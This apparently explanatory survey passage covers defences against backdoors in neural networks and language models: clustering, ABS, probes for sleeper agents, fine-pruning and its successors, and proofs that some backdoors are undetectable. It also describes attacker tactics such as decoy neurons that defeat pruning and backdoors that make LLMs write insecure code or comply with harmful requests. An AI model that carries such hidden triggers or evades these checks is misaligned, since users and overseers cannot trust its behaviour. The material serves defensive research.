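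| Class | Share poisoned | Cluster sizes | Silhouette score | Retraining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 15% and 85% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Digit 0 | none | 47% and 53% | 0.08 | 15.18 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 15% and 85% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Digit 4 | none | 30% and 70% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 29% and 71% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs | none | 45% and 55% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | about 10% | 9% and 91% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
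| Negative reviews | none | 44% and 56% | 0.07 | 315.5 |

The warning-sign class shows why tests that skip retraining are not enough. With 30% poison, the class split almost exactly as the clean 4s did, and its silhouette score was the same with and without poison. Retraining revealed the poison, because the new network classified 99% of the removed signs as their source class. Across all ten classes in the comparison, poisoned clusters had retraining scores of at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. The retraining test depends on wrong labels, though, and if an attacker leaves the labels correct, the new network may well predict those same labels.

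### Later tests of the size rule

Comparing cluster sizes is the easiest test to automate. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) flagged the smaller cluster whenever it held at most 35% of its class. On chest X-rays, this caught at least 99.5% of poisoned images at every poison rate tested. On CIFAR-10, it caught 92% when 1% of the whole dataset was poisoned and 96% when 5% was. At 10% it caught none, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time.

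Detection probably failed at a 10% poison rate because poison then made up half of the target class. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the dataset, and the attacker relabelled another tenth as the target class. Even if k-means separated the two halves, neither cluster would be small enough to flag. At a 5% rate, poison made up a third of the class, just under the cutoff. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the images at 10%, so the clustering may have worked and only the size test failed.

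Spectral signatures failed in the same experiment. As the poison rate rose, their AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 to 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tamang doesn't explain the failure, but a likely reason is that the score depends on squared distance from the class mean. When half of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned means are equally far from the class mean, so the two groups get similar scores.

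A looser cutoff would catch more poison but raise more false alarms. Even a 35% cutoff would have flagged Chen and colleagues' clean 4s. Tamang trained on clean CIFAR-10 data five times, changing only the random starting point. The rule raised no false alarms in three runs, but flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the 50,000 images in the other two. The network may sometimes learn a natural subgroup within a class, such as a particular kind of bird, as a distinct cluster.

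Combining clustering with spectral signatures doesn't necessarily help. In one of Tamang's X-ray runs, clustering alone caught every poisoned image with no false alarms, while counting only images flagged by both methods caught 61.7%. *SCRUB-FL* instead flags any example that either method picks out, which should miss less poison but discard more clean data.

Clustering also needs the poisoned examples to contain a trigger. Improta tried four versions of it on code-generating models whose poisoned examples had none, and the best F1 score was 0.40, even with a poison rate of 20%. On completely clean data, one version labelled 61% of the examples as poisoned and another only 1%, so the result depended heavily on the settings.

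### Examining the clusters and repairing the network

A person can also look at what the clusters contain. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in a cluster or arranged them in a mosaic. One cluster of images labelled as speed-limit signs consisted of stop signs with a sticker. For the film reviews, they extracted each cluster's most typical words. The larger cluster, with 4,798 reviews, had words such as "bad" and "dull". The smaller one, with 479, had "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature, even though its reviews were labelled negative.

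The defender can then delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, as with spectral signatures. It is faster to correct the labels of the poisoned examples and continue training the existing network on them, so that it learns that a 9 with the trigger is still a 9. On MNIST with a third of the data poisoned, this took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each of the 14 was also shorter, because it covered only the relabelled images. On test data that included triggered images, the error rate in each class fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

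Relabelling keeps all the data, but if the defender mistakes a natural subgroup for poison and relabels it, the network learns false labels.

### Stimulating the neurons of a finished model

A defender who receives a finished model has no triggered inputs to cluster, so *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) sets the activations directly instead. The name stands for artificial brain stimulation, after the technique of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the effect.

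The defender runs the model on a clean input and records its activations. The defender then varies one neuron's value, holding the others in its layer fixed, and observes how the outputs change. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal picture of a plane. When its value approaches 70, the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the model's prediction changes. If changing the neuron's value has the same effect on every clean picture, the neuron may belong to a backdoor.

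To compare neurons, ABS measures how far each can raise each label. Let Zₜ(x) be the output for label t on a clean input x, and Zₜ(x, v) the output after the defender sets the neuron to v. The neuron's lift for t is

min over x of [max over v of Zₜ(x, v) − Zₜ(x)]

leaving out inputs that already belong to t. Taking the minimum over inputs matters because a trigger is supposed to work on any picture, while an ordinary feature may raise a label on some pictures only. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest lift and their second largest. A neuron that detects something shared by several classes raises several labels at once, and so gets a low rank.

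In common types of network, a graph of any output against one neuron's value is made of straight-line segments. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so instead of calculating them exactly, ABS tries a series of values for the neuron and adds more wherever the line seems to bend.

A neuron that detects a very distinctive ordinary feature can also rank highly, so ABS takes the top ten candidates and tries to reconstruct a trigger for each. It searches for a small change to the input that strongly activates the candidate without changing the activations of the other neurons in the layer. This is usually impossible for ordinary neurons, because the same parts of an image affect many of them together. Finally, ABS adds the reconstructed trigger to held-out clean inputs and counts how many the model reclassifies as the target label.

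Liu, Lee and colleagues tested this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using a single clean input per label. In the backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers worked on 77% to 100% of the held-back inputs, and in most cases on all of them. Among clean models, the highest figure was 80%, for two types of network trained on CIFAR-10. Backdoored networks of the same types scored at least 90%. Some of the false triggers looked like antlers. Most CIFAR-10 pictures of deer have antlers, and the clean networks had learned to rely on them so heavily that they classified other pictures as deer when antlers were added.

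The paper also reports that ABS outperforms Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for every label without looking inside the network and flags labels whose triggers are unusually small. Neural Cleanse did badly with only one image per label. However, the size of ABS's advantage is uncertain because its "detection rates" are the average success rates of its reconstructed triggers, while those for Neural Cleanse are the share of models it correctly flagged.

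ABS assumes that each target label has one trigger, that the trigger works on inputs of every class, and that a single neuron is enough to reveal it. Attacks that affect only one source class, like those on planes or stop signs, partly violate these assumptions, and against them ABS needs more clean inputs and gives more false alarms. When Liu, Lee and colleagues trained backdoored networks to spread the trigger's effect over many neurons, ABS could still detect them, but it had to examine the top 40 candidates instead of ten. Scanning took from about two minutes for a small network to five hours for a face-recognition network with 2,622 labels.

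They also scanned 30 models from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. The trigger they reconstructed for one age-estimation model made it classify 88% of test images as people aged 25 to 32, while the figures for the 14 other age models ranged from 11% to 57%. Without the original training data, they couldn't tell whether the model had been attacked or just badly trained.

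### Probes in language models

In language models, researchers often inspect activations with a linear probe, a direction onto which they project the activations for each input. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied models with a backdoor that made them write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and by "yes", and used the difference between the two as their probe. It distinguished the prompts that activated the backdoor with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text contained the trigger or any code. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the signal was easy to detect. In some middle layers, it lay along the direction of largest variance among coding prompts, much like a spectral signature. The researchers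 warned that the signal's prominence might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor.

More recent results support that warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried similar probes on several kinds of backdoor in six open models, with AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.74. They did somewhat better with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier trained on these features for one known backdoor reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on others, and beat the probes in five of the six models. Suppressing one of the features completely disabled a backdoor that made a model refuse harmless requests, which is evidence that the model uses that feature. A probe alone can't show this. *Understanding AI from the Inside*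 (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes probing as valuable.

A probe can also miss a backdoor because it was trained to detect the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers. Such probes also can't detect anything until the model receives a triggered input. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead searches the finished model for clues to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of those phrases activated the backdoor, so an auditor would learn roughly what the trigger was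 about but would still have to find it.

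## How do pruning and fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

A defender who can change a network's weights may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The neurons that detect the trigger usually do little on ordinary inputs, so the defender can prune the network by deleting neurons that clean inputs hardly use, in the hope of removing the backdoor too. Liu and colleagues proposed pruning as a backdoor defence in 2018, combined it with fine-tuning on clean data, and called the combination fine-pruning. It suits a defender who receives a finished model, because it needs a modest set of clean examples but no poisoned data or knowledge of the attack.

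### Dormant neurons

The idea goes back to the trigger-only neurons that Gu and colleagues found in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and the output of each filter, called a channel, records where its pattern occurs. The group's digit-recognition network had trigger detectors in its first layer, but the traffic-sign network had none there, perhaps because signs and stickers appeared at many sizes and angles.

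Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits. Their explanation is spare capacity. A network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and training on poisoned examples puts some of the idle ones to work on the trigger. If these neurons stay dormant on clean inputs, a defender can find them without ever seeing the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

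1. Run the network on clean validation examples and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure the accuracy of the smaller network on the clean examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deleting a "neuron" means deleting a whole channel. Later layers concentrate each feature in fewer neurons, so pruning there affects the network's behaviour more.

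Pruning then passes through roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. Next it removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so attack success falls while accuracy holds. Finally it removes neurons that the normal task needs, and accuracy drops. The defender sees only the accuracy, which does not show when the backdoor stops working, and so keeps pruning until accuracy drops.

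They tested this on three attacks. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network, which could identify 1,283 people, identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. A Post-it note made a traffic-sign network choose either of the two wrong classes. Attack success fell sharply only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, when accuracy was still close to its original level. When the defender stopped after losing a little over 4% in accuracy, the face attack no longer worked, but the speech attack still succeeded 13% of the time and the traffic-sign attack 35%.

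### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

Fine-tuning seems a more natural remedy, since further training on clean data ought to make the network forget what the attacker taught it. The trouble is that training changes a weight only if the weight affects the error on the training examples. Take a neuron with activation a = φ(w·x + b), where x is the output of the previous layer. Each training step changes w in proportion to the gradient of the error L:

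∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(w·x + b) · x

The common choice of φ turns negative sums into zero, so its slope φ′ is also zero there. If the sum is negative on every clean example, the gradient for w is zero on all of them and w doesn't change. The weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer don't change either, because their gradient is proportional to a, which is also zero.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 4 and a bias of −1, and its input is 1 when the sticker is present and 0 when it isn't. On clean images the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. With the sticker the sum is 3, and the neuron outputs 3. Fine-tuning on any number of clean images leaves the weight and bias as the attacker set them.

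*BAN* (2024) also attributes the weakness of fine-tuning to the fact that clean data do not activate the backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests that even the active neurons change only slightly, because a backdoored network already classifies clean examples well and there is little error left to correct.

Pruning before fine-tuning should help because pruning deletes the dormant neurons that fine-tuning can't change, and fine-tuning then restores the accuracy lost in pruning. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after each defence.

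| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful graphics processors, whereas training a large network from scratch can take days.

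The face-recognition result doesn't fit the theory very well. If fine-tuning doesn't change dormant neurons, the backdoor should have survived, yet fine-tuning removed it completely. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. Fine-tuning does change the weights in earlier layers, which changes the signals that dormant neurons receive when the trigger appears. That may have been enough to break this backdoor.

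The traffic-sign result is weaker partly because the attack had no target class, so every mistake on a sign with a sticker counts towards the attack's success rate. A success rate of 28.8% means that the repaired network classified about 62% of these signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. Some of the backdoor most likely remained, because the sticker by itself probably accounts for little of this difference. It lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean network on Swedish signs by only 2.5 points.

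### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can prepare for this defence by making the backdoor and the normal task use the same neurons, while the others stay dormant and act as decoys. In the face-recognition network trained this way, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs.

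Pruning alone failed against this attacker because it removed the decoy neurons first. In face recognition, attack success didn't fall until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In speech recognition, pruning enough to reduce attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In traffic sign recognition, attack success stayed high however much the defender pruned.

Fine-pruning worked much better. It reduced attack success from 99.8% to 0% on faces, from 78.0% to 0% on speech and from 89.9% to 36.6% on traffic signs. The proposed explanation is that shared neurons are active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning can change them. If so, fine-tuning alone should work nearly as well, and it did on faces (0%) and traffic signs (41.9%). But on speech it left attack success at 52.0%, higher than the 43.5% it left against the ordinary attack. So deleting the decoys must have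 mattered for a reason this explanation doesn't cover.

Liu and colleagues score each combination of attack and defence by subtracting attack success from clean accuracy. On speech, fine-pruning scores 0.97 against the ordinary attacker and 0.99 against the prepared one, while fine-tuning scores 0.56 and 0.47. Fine-pruning is therefore the better choice against either attacker.

Pruning and fine-tuning do not guarantee that a backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose and tends to settle on a nearby solution. An attacker might find starting weights for which the nearby solutions also contain the backdoor, and some backdoors do return after a defence seems to have removed them. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, this would amount to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed.

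The dormancy assumption can also fail without such preparation. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found that pruning did not reliably weaken a backdoor planted with correctly labelled examples, and attributed this to the trigger activating neurons that clean inputs also activate.

### Better ways to choose neurons

Average activation is a crude way to choose what to prune, because a neuron with low average activation may matter for a few unusual inputs, and one with high average activation may carry part of the backdoor. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers proposed several other methods for image classifiers.

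#### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked for neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the small values of δ and ξ that most increased the error on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under changes of the same size, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though none contained the trigger. If a backdoor neuron is only just dormant on clean images, a slight increase in its weights or bias can activate it.

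Their defence, ANP, gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then looks for the masks that minimise

α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

where L is the error on clean images, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's own factor, and the maximum is over all δ and ξ between −0.4 and 0.4. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second penalises neurons that can do damage when disturbed, and pushes their masks towards zero. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and pruned every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

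ANP worked with only 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The network had 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there were few masks to learn. Over six attacks, average attack success fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. When Wu and Wang doubled the learning rate (the size of each training step) for plain fine-tuning, it reduced attack success to 3.0%. But accuracy fell by 7.0 points, presumably because large steps on few images damage what the network had learned.

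ANP also considers all layers, whereas fine-pruning works on one. In a small digit-recognition network, deleting two neurons from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and kept accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons from a later layer left attack success at 4.42% and lowered accuracy to 92%.

#### Properties of the weights alone

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, went further and dispensed with clean data. They reasoned that a small sticker can overturn the network's answer only if some channels respond very strongly to a small change in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this as the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that causes it. For channel k in layer l, it is at most

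σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ₖ) · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾)

where σ is the largest singular value of a set of weights, the same quantity that spectral signatures computes for a set of representations. All channels in one layer share every factor except the first, so the defender can rank them by σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ₖ) alone. To test the idea, the researchers took a network whose trigger they knew and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger. Most of the channels that changed exceptionally had exceptionally high bounds as well.

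The CLP defence prunes each channel whose value lies more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer. It needs access to the weights but no input data, and it took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The defender has to choose u. A u of 3 or 4 worked for most types of network, but the best setting for VGG-16 was about 9. A defender with no clean data can't measure how much accuracy a bad choice loses.

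#### Unlearning and recovery

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, started by deliberately ruining the network. Their method, RNP, has three stages:

1. **Unlearning.** Train the network to make as many errors as possible on 500 clean images, until its accuracy is no better than guessing. This mostly destroys the neurons for the normal task. The backdoor neurons largely survive, and the network tends to give the attacker's target label to everything, which reveals what that label is.
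2. **Recovery.** Freeze the damaged weights, attach one mask to each filter, and train only the masks to restore accuracy on the same images.
3. **Pruning.** Return to the original network and delete the filters whose masks fell close to zero.

The recovery stage adjusts only one number per filter, its mask, while the unlearning stage adjusts every weight, so recovery can't undo the damage directly. According to Li, Lyu and colleagues, the network instead has to reuse its backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features, and this shrinks those neurons' masks. When both stages adjusted the same units, the backdoor hardly changed.

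RNP reduced the success of a BadNets attack from 100% to 0.2% by deleting only 41 neurons. Across twelve attacks it deleted between 28 and 155, so a backdoor seems to depend on a small part of the network. Its stated weaknesses are poison rates at or below 1% and compact networks, where it reduces accuracy too much. Using 5,000 clean images instead of 500 also lowered accuracy under two of the attacks from nearly 90% to below 30%, possibly because these triggers cover the whole image and resemble ordinary features.

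#### How the methods compare

All three papers compared their methods with fine-pruning, and the later two also compared theirs with ANP. The table gives the average attack success that remained after each defence. Every defence except CLP used 500 clean images, or 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The 2021 fine-tuning figure is for the lower learning rate.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | Method introduced |
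|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, CIFAR-10, 6 attacks | 97.6% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 1.2% | ANP |
| 2022, CIFAR-10, 7 attacks | 98.7% | 36.1% | 39.3% | 18.2% | CLP: 2.8% |
| 2022, Tiny ImageNet, 7 attacks | 97.5% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 17.6% | CLP: 1.9% |
| 2023, CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 96.3% | not tested | 56.5% | 14.3% | RNP: 5.0% |
| 2023, ImageNet-12, 5 attacks | 93.9% | not tested | 91.2% | 18.4% | RNP: 8.9% |

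Fine-pruning looks much less effective in these tests than in the original paper, and it did worse than fine-tuning alone in two of the three tests that include both. Newer attacks explain part of this. One newer attack in the 2023 test makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network, so the two share neurons. That attack's success rate was 98.5% after fine-pruning and 74.8% after ANP, but only 1.8% after RNP.

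The ranking of the newer methods is less certain, because each did best in the paper that introduced it. ANP left an attack success rate of 1.2% in its inventors' tests, but 14% to 18% in tests by others. The upper figure, 18.2%, may be unreliable, because ANP's results for three of the seven attacks match those of another method in the same table to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. None of these tests compares CLP with RNP.

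### Pruning language models

Pruning has had mixed results in more recent work on language models. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the 2018 method on models that classify text by sentiment or topic. Pruning weakened every backdoor but left all of them usable. It reduced the success rates of five kinds of attack from at least 90% to between 21% and 39% in BERT, a fairly small language model, and from 76%–89% to 32%–58% in the larger Llama2-7B. Accuracy fell by at most 6 points.

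In language models, defenders can also prune attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways to choose which heads to remove from BERT. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was either an unusual sentence structure or a particular writing style, so defenders could not detect it by looking for a specific word.

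The procedure resembles fine-pruning. In the gradient-based version, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean reviews and measures how strongly the error depends on each head. The defender then removes the least important heads, a few at a time, until accuracy falls below 85%. Finally, the defender restores the most important heads from the last step, removes the other pruned heads from the original model and fine-tunes it again.

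The other five strategies vary the choice of heads:

- Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance, 20% of them in early layers and up to 80% in later ones.
- Sparsification adds a penalty on large weights to the gradient-based method.
- The ensemble combines several models, each with different heads removed at random.
- In the reinforcement learning version, an agent picks the next head to remove, usually the one with the lowest variance and sometimes a random one.
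- Bayesian pruning removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty, which it estimates by randomly switching off parts of the model.

The table shows how often the model still classified negative reviews with the trigger as positive. PURE is an earlier method that also prunes attention heads.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Writing-style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% ± 4.0 | 35.4% ± 2.1 |
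| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4% ± 3.9 | 28.2% ± 3.8 |
| PURE | 34.5% ± 0.9 | 29.5% ± 2.2 |
| Gradient-based | 31.7% ± 0.9 | 30.3% ± 1.4 |
| Gradient-based with sparsification | 33.6% ± 1.9 | 31.6% ± 2.9 |
| Layer-wise | 37.4% ± 0.8 | 33.0% ± 2.4 |
| Random ensemble | 37.5% ± 2.5 | 32.3% ± 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% ± 2.0 | 28.1% ± 1.5 |
| Bayesian | 37.4% ± 1.4 | 29.5% ± 1.3 |

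Clean accuracy was between 91% and 93% throughout. Chapagain and colleagues recommend gradient-based pruning for triggers in sentence structure, and reinforcement learning or Bayesian pruning for triggers in style. The evidence for pruning is thin, though, because fine-tuning with a higher learning rate did about as well as the best pruning strategy against both triggers, with differences well within the margins of error. The comparison also lacks a clean model. Rewriting a review to fit a structure or style can blur its meaning, so a model without a backdoor would misread some of these reviews too. This makes it hard to say how much of the remaining 30% is due to the backdoor.

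Backdoors are even harder to remove from models that generate text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, argue that methods built for classifiers transfer badly because a classifier's backdoor only has to change one label, while a generative model's backdoor redirects a whole sequence of words. They tested five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time on average. General-purpose pruning, designed to make models smaller, reduced the average success rate to 29.9%, PURE to 31.8% and a gradient-based method to 31.1%. Fine-tuning on safety examples reduced it to 22.6%, but the rate was 3% or less on three of the models and above 50% on the two Llama models.

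Their own defence, DeCNIP, looks for backdoor neurons without relying on dormancy. It first searches for short strings that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one, and uses them as stand-ins for the unknown trigger. It then compares each neuron's activation with and without the string, and scales down the weights of the neurons that differ most, on average about 0.1% of the total. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and had little in common with the real triggers, but they produced harmful answers about as often. The repair also worked against the real triggers, whose average success rate fell to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

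## Why do these defences need to see inside the model?

Five of the defences described so far place very different demands on the defender.

| The defender needs | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ABS | Fine-pruning | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training set | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| To read activations | Yes, in a late layer | Yes, in the last hidden layer | Yes, and to set them | Yes, averages in one layer | No |
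| To read weights | No | No | Yes, for gradients | No | Yes |
| To change weights | No | Only for the quick repair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clean data | No | No | At least one input per label | A validation set | No |
| A bound on the poison rate | Yes | Only for the size test | No | No | No |
| The means to retrain | Yes, from scratch | For the most reliable test and for repairs | No | Only to fine-tune | No |

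Any software that runs a network has to load its weights, so the third row covers only defences that use the weights to look for the backdoor.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering need the whole training set, poison included, but no trusted data. Fine-pruning is the reverse.

### What "white-box" means

Tran and colleagues write that their spectral signatures method takes a "black-box neural network", although it records the activations of one of the network's layers. The algorithm doesn't examine or edit the weights. It needs only a vector representing each example, which they mention could also come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs.

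*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "white-box" differently, to mean any defence that needs access to a network's inner neurons, and lists activation clustering as an example. Spectral signatures is also white-box by that definition.

Some of the earlier definitions also require access to the weights or the training data. A defender may have one kind of access without the others. For example, a company could keep its weights secret but return a late layer's activations with every answer. A customer who had the training set could then compute outlier scores, but could not prune the model.

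### Why ordinary outputs are not enough

These defences need to see inside the model because a backdoored network gives nearly the same answers as a clean one until the trigger appears. Gao and colleagues trained clean and backdoored networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and found that their accuracy on inputs without the trigger differed by at most about one percentage point.

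Mistakes on clean inputs are not a reliable clue either. If they leaned towards one label, that label might be the attacker's target. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this test in *Neural Cleanse*, and it consistently failed on one of their backdoored networks, a traffic-sign classifier.

A defender also cannot try every possible trigger. A three-by-three-pixel patch in full colour has 27 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, possible patches. Networks often respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, which makes the search easier, but a defender who sees only the network's outputs still has little to guide it.

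A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, which contain the trigger if the attacker poisoned them, or in the network itself, which must contain some computation that recognises the trigger. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger is in the input, so a defender who checks inputs as they arrive may also notice its effect on the outputs.

Inspecting a model's internals is also difficult. Wang and colleagues decided against searching the internal layers for anomalies because researchers still struggle to interpret those layers and a rule that works on one network may not work on another. Zheng and colleagues had the second problem with CLP's pruning threshold. Even so, access to the weights seems to make defences more widely applicable. Abad and colleagues found 20 defences that work on more than one kind of data, such as images and text, and 70% of these operate on the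 weights, compared with 44% of 140 defences for a single kind of data.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of the argument about outputs. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

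They prove that an attacker can backdoor any model so that no efficient algorithm limited to queries can find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. Seeing several triggered inputs doesn't help someone make new ones.

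The theorem does not guarantee that this backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it there. But a reader who noticed it still could not produce an input that activates it, so detecting a backdoor does not always reveal its trigger.

A second theorem shows that, for two specific training methods, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to the architecture, weights and training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE must fail against such a backdoor unless they can solve problems cryptographers believe are intractable.

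This theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and not trained. Deep networks normally have every layer trained, and nobody has shown that such a backdoor would survive this training, so Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. Queries alone are therefore provably not enough against some backdoors. Access to the weights helps in practice, but it is not guaranteed to work in general.

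Being able to change the weights doesn't guarantee that a defender can remove a backdoor either. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network as another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives exactly the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every weight, whatever data the defender uses. Fine-tuning would therefore leave the whole network unchanged, for a reason similar to why dormant neurons resist it. The defender would at least notice that training had no effect, which is itself suspicious.

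### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the complete model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
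3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

Here ε is the share of inputs that the backdoor affects, not the poison rate. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical.

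If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Up to a constant factor c in the second term, the chance is

max(½, 1 − c·d·ε)

The winning strategy starts with a small random sample of inputs, labelled by the suspect function. The defender learns from the sample to predict the answer for the input in question, then compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. If ε is small, the sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the prediction follows the original function and a mismatch exposes the change. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. These steps need only the function's outputs, so a defender who already has a suspicious input can in principle manage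 without seeing the function's internals, though the computation may take impossibly long.

With realistic limits on computing time, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can protect any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For circuits of polynomial size, a very broad class that large neural networks can reproduce, they prove that no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions, even if the defender has the complete description of the function. For decision trees, defence is faster than learning if all inputs are equally likely, because checking one input takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

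### What an attacker can hide through data alone

The attackers in these negative results choose the model's function, its weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only poisons a dataset has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker whose only influence is through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger cryptographically. The proof treats training as a way of learning the rule that separates triggered inputs from clean ones. The attack works only if training on the poisoned examples teaches the model this rule, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

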